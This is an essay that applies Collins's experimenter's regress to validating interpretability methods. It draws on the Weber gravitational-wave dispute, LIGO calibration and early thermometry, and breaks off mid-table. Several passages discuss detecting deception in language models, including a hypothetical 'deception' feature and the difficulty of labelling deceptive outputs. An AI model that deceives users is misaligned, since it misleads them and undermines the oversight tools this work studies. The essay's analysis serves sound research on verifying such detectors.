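# The experimenter's regress and epistemic iteration in validating interpretability methods

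## The circle between trusting a method and trusting its results

A neural network is a large collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network performs some task well. Developers design the training process but not the computation it produces, and in almost all cases they do not understand that computation (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain it. An interpretability method takes a trained network's internals and returns a claim about what the network represents or how it computes.

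The sociologist Harry Collins described the experimenter's regress in the 1980s after studying the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they need a good instrument to know which results are correct. They can escape this circle if they have another way to learn the right answer, which they often lack when looking for something new.

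Interpretability methods are instruments in this sense, and researchers need them most when they have no other way to get the answer. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Would this change your answer?*, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation of that behaviour directly. Researchers instead test methods on networks that should contain nothing to find, and on networks in which they have planted a mechanism or a hidden trait. They also compare methods with each other, or see whether a method helps with a task that someone can judge independently. Each test relies on its own assumptions, which determine how far it breaks the circle.

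### What the methods take in and return

Most methods work on activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce while it processes an input.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, contributed to an output. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "fish". The method takes the network and the photograph and returns a score for every pixel, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. If the high scores fall on the angler's fingers, the claim is that the network relied on the fingers. (Sharkey and colleagues report that some image models do identify fish this way.) Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be misleading about what would happen if the fingers were absent.

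A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. To build a probe for truth, they collect simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", run the network on them, and train the classifier to predict from the activations whether each statement is true or false. This training requires someone to label the statements first. The trained probe can then classify a new statement as true or false from its activations. A probe that succeeds shows only that the activations carry the information, which the network may not use.

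A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. They call each direction a feature, which they take to represent one property of the input or of the computation. For a sentence about a late train, the active features might include one for rail travel and one for complaints. In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, an AI agent could pick up to 32 positions in a text and see the 15 most active features at each, along with an automatically generated description of each feature. A description may be wrong even if the list of directions is sound.

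A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. They find circuits mainly by causal intervention, changing an internal activation and observing how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is" and stores the activations. She then runs it on "the capital of France is", but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the Italian prompt. If the answer moves from "Paris" to "Rome", that component matters to the choice between the two. Repeating this across components yields a candidate circuit. The procedure does not detect components that handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

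All of these outputs are claims, and a claim can sound right without being faithful to what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and report that people can often find a plausible description even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space. Morcos and Leavitt had earlier argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field's reliance on intuition had in some cases produced illusory progress. A common remedy is to check a description with a different method from the one that suggested it, but this helps only to the extent that researchers already have reason to trust the second method.

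### The regress as an argument

Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on the relevant chapter, quotes Collins's statement of the problem. Physicists cannot tell whether their gravitational-wave detector is good until it gives the right result. The right result depends on whether there are waves to detect, and finding that out takes a good detector. In most laboratory work this problem goes unnoticed, because a successful result shows that the experimenter did the job properly. Collins had studied one such case, a type of laser whose builders can see whether it works. He argued that when scientists don't agree on what counts as success, their disagreement about which experiments were competent is the same as their disagreement about the phenomenon.

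For interpretability the argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers may rely on what a method returns about a network only if they have grounds for thinking the method reliable on questions of that kind.
2. Those grounds would consist of a record of correct answers to such questions.
3. To mark an answer as correct, researchers must know what the network in fact represents or computes.
4. For the questions at issue, they can learn this only through interpretability methods.
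5. So they must already rely on some interpretability method in order to build the record that would entitle them to rely on one.

The argument is only as strong as the claim that researchers have no other way to find the answer. When they do have another way, they can use it to check the method without already trusting the method's results.

A team might train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations and find a feature whose automatic description reads "deception". The feature is active when the model gives a user false information, but nobody knows, independently of the autoencoder, whether the model has any internal state of deceiving. One researcher thinks such models probably deceive, so she takes the finding as a sign that the autoencoder works. Her colleague thinks they probably don't, so he takes the same finding as a sign that the autoencoder produces misleading labels.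 He thinks the feature may only respond to talk about liars. They would also disagree about a search that found no deception feature, since that could mean either that the model is honest or that the method can't detect deception.

Testing whether the feature separates deceptive outputs from honest ones requires clear examples of each. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with enough confidence. They consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

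Part of the difficulty is defining deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to state something one does not believe. A model that outputs a falsehood may have made an error, or it may be playing a role or writing fiction. Labelling an output "deceptive" therefore already assumes something about the model's internal states, which the method was meant to establish. Labels would be easy to get if the definition dropped intention and counted any output that predictably misleads users, but a feature that matched them would provide little information about the internal states the detector was meant to reveal.

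The circle is looser where researchers can check a method's results independently. Williams and colleagues recount the history of probes for truth, which the computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell presented as a way to extract a language model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes often picked up features that correlate with truth in the training set but may not in broader contexts. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets and intervened on the directions their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Critics could catch the original failure because they knew which statements were true without using an interpretability method. But knowing whether a statement is true does not establish whether a model believes it. Levinstein and Herrmann insisted that a state that carries information counts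 as a belief only if the system uses it.

### Ordinary error and underdetermination

The experimenter's regress is much more troubling than the familiar fact that instruments make mistakes. A medical laboratory can state that its test gives a false positive in, say, two per cent of healthy people, because it has run the test on people whose health it established in some other way. A doctor who knows this rate can repeat the test, correct for the error, or decide that it is too large. In the regress, there are no independently established cases from which to calculate an error rate.

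Underdetermination means that more than one theory can fit the same evidence. It applies to neural networks because many different algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not show which of them a network runs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a stronger result by Méloux and colleagues, who found that more than one explanation of the same behaviour can meet the field's own criteria.

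Each of the two problems would remain if the other were solved. If a researcher had an instrument that everyone rightly trusted, the regress would disappear, but several explanations might still fit every reading. If the network had exactly one correct explanation, she would still have to find out whether her instrument had returned it. In practice the problems make each other worse, because when two methods disagree, one of them may be faulty, or both may have found a legitimate description of the same network.

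### Earlier links between measurement and AI

No published work appears to apply Collins's regress by name to interpretability. Its application here is an inference from his sociological account of physics. Several writers have raised similar problems from other starting points.

The closest work is *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), a philosophical paper on methods for explaining AI systems. It proposes that explanations deserve trust when different methods produce the same one in comparable contexts. It acknowledges that all the methods may agree on a wrong explanation, so it requires each method to pass a robustness test on its own first. The paper identifies the difficulty well, but robustness cannot fully resolve it, because a method can be consistently wrong, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes applying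 the formal theory of measurement to AI, on the hypothesis that AI systems have stable attributes beneath their observable behaviour. The two researchers in the example above disagree partly about whether deception is such an attribute.

In *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared interpretability tools to thermometers. He was responding to a popular proposal for automating interpretability, in which people write explanations of parts of a network and a second network learns to imitate them. He argued that the equivalent for heat would be to have people stick their fingers in things, report how hot they feel, and train a network to reproduce the reports. A thermometer does better because its output is a single number whose meaning everyone shares, and because that number predicts what happens elsewhere. For example, when a hotter object touches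 a colder one, the first cools and the second warms. A good interpretability tool would need the same kind of output. Commenters on the essay doubted how far the analogy holds. One noted that physicists understand the laws that govern temperature, whereas nobody has comparable laws for alignment.

Others have started from *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang about how people could test thermometers before they had one they could trust. Chang's answer is epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarises as starting inquiry from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. In an essay on the book, a member of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, argues that agreement between very different instruments suggests a single common cause worth measuring, but doubts that an AI system's capability reduces to one number as temperature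 does. Another essay warns that an experiment on whether a model accepts correction supports conclusions only about correction as that experiment measured it, and adds that, unlike temperature, AI systems change from year to year. These essays are about capability and alignment, and do not work through how to test interpretability methods.

### Two observers and one positive result

A calculation shows how the same result can lead two careful people to disagree about whether a method is reliable. Suppose the method tests for some property of a network, such as a deception feature. A reliable method gives a positive with probability 0.9 if the property is present and 0.1 if it is absent. An unreliable method gives a positive half the time, whether or not the property is present. Both observers start with a probability of 0.5 that the method is reliable, and both treat this as independent of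 whether the property is present. They differ only on the probability that the property is present, which the doubter puts at 0.1 and the believer at 0.9.

The method returns a positive. For the doubter, a reliable method had only a small chance of doing so: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An unreliable one had a chance of 0.5. By Bayes's rule, her new probability that the method is reliable is

(0.5 × 0.18) ÷ (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.26.

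For the believer, a reliable method had a chance of 0.82, and the same formula gives 0.41 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.62.

| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Property present, before | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Method reliable, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Method reliable, after one positive | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Property present, after one positive | 0.21 | 0.95 |

An observer who gives the property a prior probability *p* expects a positive from a reliable method with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which exceeds 0.5 only when *p* does. A positive therefore raises trust in the method among people who already thought the property likely and lowers it among people who thought it unlikely, and neither group has reasoned badly. The circle is still less strict here than in Collins's wording, because both groups become more confident that the property is present. A positive can therefore count as evidence for the property even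 while the method's reliability is in doubt.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) analysed the general form of this problem in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They compared several strategies for a scientist whose instrument is not fully reliable, including repeating the measurement, testing other consequences of the hypothesis, finding theoretical support for the instrument, and calibrating it. In their 2003 version of the model, a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one gives random results, much like the coin-tossing method above.

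Repeating a test can raise trust in a method if each reading from an unreliable method would be like a fresh coin toss. In that case, the doubter's trust is still 0.26 after two positives, but it reaches about 0.65 after five and 0.97 after ten, because a coin rarely produces a long run of positives. Many interpretability methods, however, return the same answer when run again on the same network with the same settings, so they also repeat their errors. Later positives from these methods add nothing, and the observers stay at 0.26 and 0.62 however often they repeat the test.

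Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that a hypothesis sometimes gains more support from repeated use of one instrument than from several independent ones. Suppose that a reliable instrument is always right, that an unreliable one gives a positive at random one time in five, and that each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable. Two positives from one instrument multiply the odds on the hypothesis by 7.25, while two positives from separate instruments multiply them by about 5.1. The single instrument does better here because an unreliable one would seldom give two positives in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. This advantage depends on the numbers. With the values given to the doubter and the believer, and fresh readings each time, two independent methods do better than one method used twice.

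Calibration changes the situation more. Suppose the two observers first run the method on five cases whose answers they already know, and it gets all five right. A reliable method does this with probability 0.9⁵ and an unreliable one with probability 0.5⁵, so both observers raise their trust to about 0.95, whatever they think about the disputed property. When the method then gives a positive on the disputed network, the doubter's trust falls only to 0.87, and her probability for the property rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The calculation assumes that a method reliable on the five known cases is equally reliable on the unknown one. Physicists argued over a similar assumption when Weber's critics calibrated their detectors against his.

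## The dispute over gravitational-wave detectors and calibration

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that large masses produce gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, when they accelerate. These waves are extremely weak by the time they reach the Earth. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors for them in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s physicists disagreed about whether he had detected any. Collins (2016) recalls in *The book, the author, the community and expertise* that he came to the dispute at its peak. He based his case study on interviews with eight scientists in 1972 and another 14 in 1975 and 1976.

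### Weber's detectors and claims

The philosopher Romina Zuppone's doctoral thesis describes Weber's detector as a solid aluminium cylinder, 1.53 metres long and 0.66 metres across, with a mass of 1.4 tons. A passing gravitational wave should make the bar vibrate at its natural frequency, about 1,660 cycles per second. Crystals attached to the bar turned its vibration into a voltage, which Weber amplified and recorded. He kept the bar in a vacuum chamber and used separate instruments to pick up earth tremors, sound and electromagnetic interference.

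Weber could not eliminate the thermal vibration of a bar at room temperature, which now and then produced a peak as large as the signal he wanted. He therefore placed a second bar at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and looked for peaks that crossed a threshold at both sites at once. Some random peaks would also coincide. To estimate how many, he shifted one record against the other by several seconds and counted again, since a wave travelling at the speed of light could not cause two peaks that far apart. His evidence for gravitational waves was the excess of coincidences at zero delay over this chance level.

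In 1969 Weber announced about seven coincident pulses a day, which he attributed to gravitational waves. A year later he reported that the signal was strongest when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. A disturbance in the laboratory would be unlikely to vary with the galaxy's position in the sky, and Zuppone quotes one of Weber's critics, James Levine, as saying that this result probably persuaded many other groups to start looking. But the signal peaked only once every 24 hours. The Earth is almost transparent to gravitational waves, so a source should produce a second peak twelve hours later, when it is on the far side of the planet. Weber's later publications dropped the 24-hour pattern.

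The number of pulses was also hard to believe. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, explained that a pulse from within the galaxy would mean that a large fraction of the Sun's mass had turned into gravitational waves. At several pulses a day, much of the galaxy's mass would disappear in about 100 million years, but other evidence put the galaxy's age at around 10 billion years. The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin (2010) gives the discrepancy as a factor of 1,000 in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*.

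### The experiments that found nothing

Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none. This did not settle the dispute immediately, because a group that finds nothing may have built a poor detector. According to Feiten, Weber criticised all six experiments, and his critics found fault with five of them.

Levine and Richard Garwin, both at IBM, tried to rule out a fault in their own detector. They used a single 480-kilogram bar and placed an electrically charged plate near one end. A known voltage on the plate gave the bar a push of known energy, much as a brief gravitational wave might. They gave the bar 100 pushes at random times, each with three times its average thermal energy, and ran their normal analysis without giving the program their times. The program found 98 of the pushes above the usual threshold.

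They had also tested the analysis on simulated data, with and without artificial waves, and fixed several bugs. When they connected the recorder to a signal generator in place of the bar, it still registered about one large pulse a day. They traced this to a design flaw in the electronics and corrected it. If they had gone straight to the bar, the pulses could have looked like rare signals from space.

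In 27 days of data from December 1973, the IBM detector recorded only one pulse well above the noise. At Weber's rate of seven a day, it would have recorded about 190. Garwin and Levine concluded that pulses strong enough for Weber to detect efficiently were not arriving. This conclusion depended on the electrical push they used for calibration affecting the detector in roughly the same way as a gravitational wave.

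### Garwin's letter and Weber's replies

The best-known public exchange is Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (December 1974), a letter from Garwin followed by a reply from Weber. Garwin first described an error that David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found in Weber's computer program. The program divided each record into 1,000 intervals of 0.1 seconds. If a peak from one bar fell in the first or last interval, the program wrongly paired it with the next peak from the other bar. Garwin wrote that this error alone had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape from June 1973.

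Garwin added that Weber's published excess of coincidences was too narrow. It fell entirely within a single tenth of a second, but when Levine simulated the Maryland equipment, its filter spread genuine coincidences over several such intervals. He concluded that the published coincidences could not have come from gravitational waves.

Weber had also reported at conferences an excess of 2.6 standard deviations between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. Chance produces an excess at least that large about once in 200 tries, if the experimenter has chosen in advance where to look. The excess appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which matched a known difference between the two clocks. But Weber's group had wrongly assumed that both laboratories used the same time zone. One used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the matching peaks were four hours apart and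 could not have come from a wave passing through both bars.

Garwin's last criticism concerned selection. At a conference earlier that year, Weber had said that when his group failed to find an excess, "we try harder". To show what this could lead to, Levine generated two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences at zero delay. Chance should have produced 1,811 coincidences, with a standard deviation of 42. Levine got 258 more than that, an excess of six standard deviations, although the data contained no signal.

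Weber admitted the programming error, but denied that it affected his conclusions. He said he had never relied entirely on computer analysis of one series of tapes, and that he knew the experiment from counts made as the data arrived and from pen-and-ink charts. Two other laboratories had made larger errors than his when they analysed the same tape. After 14 months all the groups had reached reasonable agreement, and the corrected tape still gave eight events a day. He had not claimed the Rochester result in a published paper, and said that after all known corrections the excess had moved to zero delay and grown. He also objected that IBM's first bar had only a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector.

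The argument continued a year later in Physics Today's *More on gravity waves* (November 1975). Garwin pointed out that Weber had never published the counts and charts he said he relied on. Weber answered that he had sent Garwin the counts in February 1974, and that three independent scientists had checked the computing for the disputed tape. He now put the tape's excess at 5.7 standard deviations.

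Some of these criticisms avoided the experimenter's regress. Physicists could see that Weber's program paired the wrong peaks, or that two clocks were four hours apart, without knowing whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. But finding these mistakes removed only some of Weber's evidence, and he maintained that an excess remained after the corrections. To conclude that the waves he described did not exist, physicists also had to believe that the other detectors would have registered them.

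### Two ways to look for a pulse

Weber processed his signals differently from most of his critics. At any moment, a bar's vibration has a size and a phase, which together define a point on a plane with coordinates *x* and *y*. The point's distance from the centre is the size of the vibration, and the square of that distance, *x*² + *y*², is proportional to the energy. Heat makes the point wander, while a short pulse makes it jump by some amount **d** that doesn't depend on its previous position **v**.

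The critics used what physicists called the linear algorithm. It predicts where the point should be a fraction of a second later, allowing for the natural fading of the vibration, and subtracts this from where the point actually is. The result is an estimate of **d** itself. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm, which looks for changes in energy. Leaving the fading aside, a jump changes the energy by

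2**v**·**d** + |**d**|²,

so the result depends on what the bar was already doing. Suppose the point is 10 units from the centre and a pulse moves it by 2. If the jump is directly outwards, the energy rises from 100 to 144. If it is at right angles, the energy rises only to 104, and if it is inwards, the energy falls to 64. The nonlinear algorithm therefore registers the same pulse as +44, +4 or −36, while the linear one gives 4 each time.

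For short pulses this is a strong argument for the linear algorithm, and Franklin reports that Weber accepted it. But Weber found more events with the nonlinear algorithm and inferred that the waves were not short. In the 1975 exchange he credited his student Gustave Rydbeck with suggesting that the pulses were longer than Garwin had assumed and changed frequency as they passed, and so moved the point outwards more often than heat did. In 1976 Weber's group reported long periods in which the nonlinear algorithm gave an excess of more than four standard deviations and the linear one gave essentially no excess.

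Weber used his results to decide which algorithm was better, then used that algorithm to support the results. Franklin regards this as tuning the analysis to get a signal. Weber could answer that he was learning about the waves, because if they existed and came in long pulses, the nonlinear algorithm might well be the right choice.

Others could test the consequences of his suggestion, however. The critics reanalysed their own data with the nonlinear algorithm and still found nothing. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow searched for longer pulses and found none. Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp, who had kept their experiment as close to Weber's as possible, published a comparison of both methods in 1978 and found no hint of a common signal in their two detectors with either one. Weber had argued that one large pulse could make the nonlinear algorithm register several events, but Levine replied that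 the algorithm would multiply noise in the same way, so this would not help a signal stand out.

Calibration added to the case against Weber. When the critics put pulses of known energy into their bars, the linear algorithm detected them. According to Franklin, Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his procedure. However, Weber wrote in 1977 that his group would notice false signals that it occasionally inserted into its data stream. This tests the data processing but not the bar's response.

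### Collins's objection to calibration

According to *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011), by about 1975 nobody but Weber believed that he had detected gravitational waves, and he never changed his mind. Collins wanted to know how so many scientists came to agree when any single negative result could have been due to a poor detector.

Scientists gave Collins many reasons in interviews for trusting one experiment over another that had little to do with the apparatus. Feiten's list of these reasons, taken from Collins's book, includes the experimenter's personality, reputation, nationality and past failures, the size of the laboratory, and whether the scientist worked in industry or at a university. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could settle which results were valid, so scientists turned to other criteria. Feiten rightly questions this inference, since scientists may use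 personal impressions to save time even when better criteria are available.

In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) gives Garwin much of the credit for ending the dispute. Others had published negative results but allowed that their own skill might be at fault. Garwin was the first to state in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and this seemed to encourage others to do the same. A member of one critical group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no detection would have "sunk without trace".

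Collins also argued that physicists could have explained the conflicting results differently. If Weber and his critics were measuring at different frequencies, both might have been right, and physicists would have concluded that the waves occur only at Weber's frequency. Deciding which experiments were good therefore also meant deciding what gravitational waves were like.

Calibration tests a detector with a surrogate signal, a known, artificial pulse that stands in for the unknown signal. This seems to avoid the difficulty, because the experimenter knows when she has put the pulse into the bar, but Collins (1985) points out in *Changing Order* that it assumes the two signals affect the detector in nearly the same way. Weber's critics eventually persuaded him to calibrate with electrical pulses, and the results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins thinks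 Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test.

One scientist objected to calibrating with electrical pulses because a pulse pushes one end of the detector's bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. He tried instead to calibrate his detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected this test too. A rotating mass close to the detector pulls on it through ordinary gravitational attraction, which is not the same as a wave from a distant star. Any source that experimenters could build would be open to a similar objection.

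Collins concluded that calibration ends a dispute because scientists agree to limit how they interpret the results, not simply because it supplies an external standard: "It is the control on interpretation which breaks the circle". A perfect calibration record shows that a detector responds to the surrogate signal used to test it. But a physicist who thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that the surrogate resembles the real signal will keep some of her doubts, however many surrogate pulses the detector finds.

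Drever's group showed that experimenters can sometimes test this kind of doubt. In 1970 Weber had suggested that a gravitational wave might release energy stored in a bar, which would make the bar far more sensitive than calculations implied. The group gave its detector pulses too small to register, and none became detectable in two months. It also gave the bar trains of five equal pulses. If the first pulse had released stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but they did not. Weber could still have maintained that only real gravitational waves release the energy, but he would then have been defending an effect that nobody could produce in a laboratory, and he would still have had to explain why detectors much like his own had found nothing.

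### Franklin's answer

Franklin argues that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim and did not need to settle the matter by negotiation. He sees calibration as one of several strategies for supporting a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he wrote with Slobodan Perovic, describes these strategies with examples. Two of the strategies come from the philosopher Ian Hacking.

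| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Intervene and see the predicted effect | Stain a cell and watch it change colour under the microscope |
| Confirm the result with a different instrument | Several types of microscope show the same dense bodies in cells |
| Calibrate on a known phenomenon | A new spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen |
| Reproduce an artefact that should be there | A sample in oil also shows the spectrum of the oil |
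| Rule out errors and other explanations | Researchers exclude faulty transmission, lightning and dust as causes of apparent electrical discharges in Saturn's rings |
| Argue from the results themselves | A faulty telescope would hardly invent moons of Jupiter that obey Kepler's third law |
| Explain the result with a well-supported theory | Two measurements of the W boson's mass agree with the predicted value |
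| Use an apparatus based on a well-supported theory | The electron microscope and the radio telescope |
| Use statistics | Particle physicists raised their usual standard from three to four standard deviations because they were examining so many graphs |

Weber's critics used several of these strategies. They calibrated their detectors, exchanged data and analysis programs to check one another's work, and tested whether longer pulses or the choice of algorithm could explain their failure to find anything. Weber's results had suffered from a programming error, a mistake about clocks and possible selection bias. Franklin accepts that the physicists followed no formal rule, such as a fixed number of mistakes after which a result loses its credibility, but he thinks their judgement was reasonable. He also accepts that no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result.

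This is a good answer to the claim that only social pressure could have ended the dispute. The separate checks had different weaknesses, so someone who wanted to defend Weber needed a different excuse for each. An objection to electrical pulses could not explain the four-hour difference between the clocks, or why nonlinear analysis of the critics' own data found no events. Franklin's answer to Collins's point about calibration alone is weaker. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he replies that the case is not typical, because in most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and when that is unclear, physicists work hard to show that it is adequate. That makes the regress rarer, but experiments that look for something entirely new still face it.

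### Collins's reply and later views

Collins replied in 1994, in the same journal issue as Franklin's main criticism. He says Franklin misunderstands him, and that he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that scientists cannot repeat an experiment. On this reading, the two men's claims are compatible. Collins holds that the evidence did not force everyone to accept the critics' conclusion, and Franklin holds that it gave the critics good reason to reach it.

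Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that the debate repeats a much older one about scepticism. The ancient sceptics asked how anyone could settle a disagreement without a standard of truth, or justify that standard without relying on another. Later "mitigated" sceptics conceded that certainty was unavailable but thought people could still tell better arguments from worse ones. Godin and Gingras propose that scientists reach agreement in this way. Their comparison explains why no experiment could satisfy a critic determined to doubt everything, but not why physicists doubted Weber's bars so much more than other instruments.

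In *The Experimenters' Regress Reconsidered* (2016), the philosopher Uljana Feest considers psychology experiments on the "Mozart effect", a supposed improvement in people's reasoning after they listen to Mozart. She agrees with Franklin that scientists use strategies to support their results, but thinks he gives too little weight to the unwritten skill that experiments require. She thinks Collins recognises this skill but does not explain why scientists have good reason to doubt particular experiments. She argues that such doubts can be productive because they lead researchers to learn more about what they are studying.

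Franklin's defence of calibration relies on keeping it separate from the result that scientists want to establish. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that this separation is less clear at the collider, where calibration and measurement are closely connected. Physicists there adjust their detectors partly with familiar particles, such as the Z boson, that come from the same collisions as the new particles they hope to find. Perovic thinks Franklin's side must therefore give up the claim that calibration is fully independent of the results, but denies that the regress follows. The Z boson suggests a reason, since earlier experiments had already measured its mass and physicists could recognise a wrong value from a badly adjusted detector.

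The philosopher Nora Mills Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), also denies that calibration has to be circular. Calibration relies on earlier procedures, which rely on others, and in practice physicists stop at assumptions that they accept provisionally. These assumptions guarantee less than a secure foundation would, but later results may conflict with them and force physicists to revise them.

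### When the regress is severe

The regress caused little trouble for the laser builders Collins studied. They were building transverse excited atmospheric (TEA) lasers, which produce a powerful infrared beam. Bob Harrison, a scientist with experience of such lasers and good contacts among experts, had great difficulty getting his own to work, but no one doubted that a working one should be able to vaporise concrete. When his did not, he knew that the fault lay in the apparatus, and he kept looking until he found it.

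Weber's gravitational-wave bars had no independent test comparable to checking whether a laser can vaporize concrete. The experimenter's regress is most severe in cases like this, where the disputed result is also the only accepted test of the instrument.

Calibration can provide another test, but it helps more when experimenters can produce the thing they are looking for. The maker of a spectrometer can test it on hydrogen, the kind of substance it will later measure. Nobody could make a detectable gravitational wave, so physicists had to push the bar electrically and argue that it would respond to a wave in a similar way. That argument is harder to make when experimenters know less about what they are trying to detect.

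Researchers can also explain away failures more easily when they know little about the target. Because nobody had observed a gravitational wave, Weber could propose that the real pulses were long, unlike the short pulses used for calibration. General relativity limited this freedom because physicists could use it to estimate roughly how a bar should respond and how many waves to expect. A theory without independent support would have limited it less. Weber's suggestions also became less convincing as other groups tested them and found nothing.

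Levine's random numbers illustrate a further danger, that experimenters who can adjust their thresholds after seeing the results may find a signal whether or not there is one. Their successes then provide little evidence that the instrument works. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the thresholds in advance, which does not require knowing whether the signal exists.

### What LIGO added

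Physicists had good evidence for gravitational waves before they detected any directly. Hulse and Taylor had discovered a pulsar in orbit with another star. As Zuppone explains, the two stars were losing orbital momentum, and the best explanation was that gravitational waves were carrying it away. This gave physicists a reason to trust the theory without relying on a gravitational-wave detector.

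The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State. Each splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms with mirrors at the ends. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and shortens the other by much less than the width of a proton, and this changes the light that returns. To calibrate the detectors, physicists shine another laser on a mirror. The light pushes the mirror by an amount they can calculate from the laser's power.

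They also carry out hardware injections, in which they move the mirrors as a particular wave should move them, such as one from two merging black holes. This tests the sensitivity of the equipment and also whether the whole system, from the mirrors to the computer analysis, can find a faint signal of the right shape and correctly work out what caused it.

In a blind injection, a small group secretly adds a signal to the data, and the rest of the team has to decide whether it is real. In September 2007 the team found a possible signal, which it called the Equinox Event, but after a long analysis it was not confident enough to claim a detection. In March 2009 it learned that the signal had been an injection. A stronger signal appeared in September 2010, and the team wrote a full paper announcing a discovery before learning in March 2011 that this signal was also an injection. These exercises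 tested how the scientists chose their thresholds and judged their evidence, which Garwin thought Weber had done badly. A team that knows any signal may be an injection also has less reason to keep adjusting its analysis until one appears.

On 14 September 2015 both detectors recorded a signal that lasted about a fifth of a second, reaching Louisiana about seven milliseconds before Washington State. Many members of the team suspected another blind injection until its leaders confirmed there had been none. A search for short bursts of any shape had picked out the signal within minutes. It rose in frequency and then died away, as general relativity predicts for two merging black holes. The team estimated that noise would produce such a strong match less than once in 200,000 years.

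These checks still depended on the assumption Collins identified, that a surrogate signal affects the detector as a real one would. Physicists rely on general relativity to conclude that pushing a mirror with a laser has the same effect on the light as a gravitational wave changing the distance between mirrors. They also use the theory to choose the shape of many injections. A physicist who rejected general relativity could therefore object to LIGO's calibration much as Weber might have objected to the electrical pulses, but she would have to explain why two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart had recorded the pattern the theory predicted.

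Two years later, astronomers obtained a check that did not depend on any mirror or injected signal. In August 2017, LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, observed gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. About 1.7 seconds after the merger signal ended, a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays. Within hours, telescopes found a new point of light in a galaxy within the region of sky that LIGO and Virgo had indicated.

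## How thermometers were tested without a trusted thermometer

The physicists at LIGO had a well-tested theory of what they were looking for. The makers of the first thermometers had no such theory of heat, and they would have needed thermometers to test one. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* reconstructs how they still ended up with instruments that almost everyone trusts.

### The problem of nomic measurement

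An ordinary thermometer is a narrow glass tube containing a liquid that expands as it warms. Its maker marks the liquid's level as 0 when the tube is in melting ice and as 100 when it is in boiling water, then divides the space between the marks into equal parts. These parts stand for equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. Chang calls the difficulty of testing such an assumption the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, breaks the problem into four steps.

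1. An experimenter wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid.
3. To make the inference she needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. She cannot discover or test f by experiment, because she would have to know the values of X as well as those of Y.

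The problem mattered in practice because thermometers containing different liquids disagreed.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
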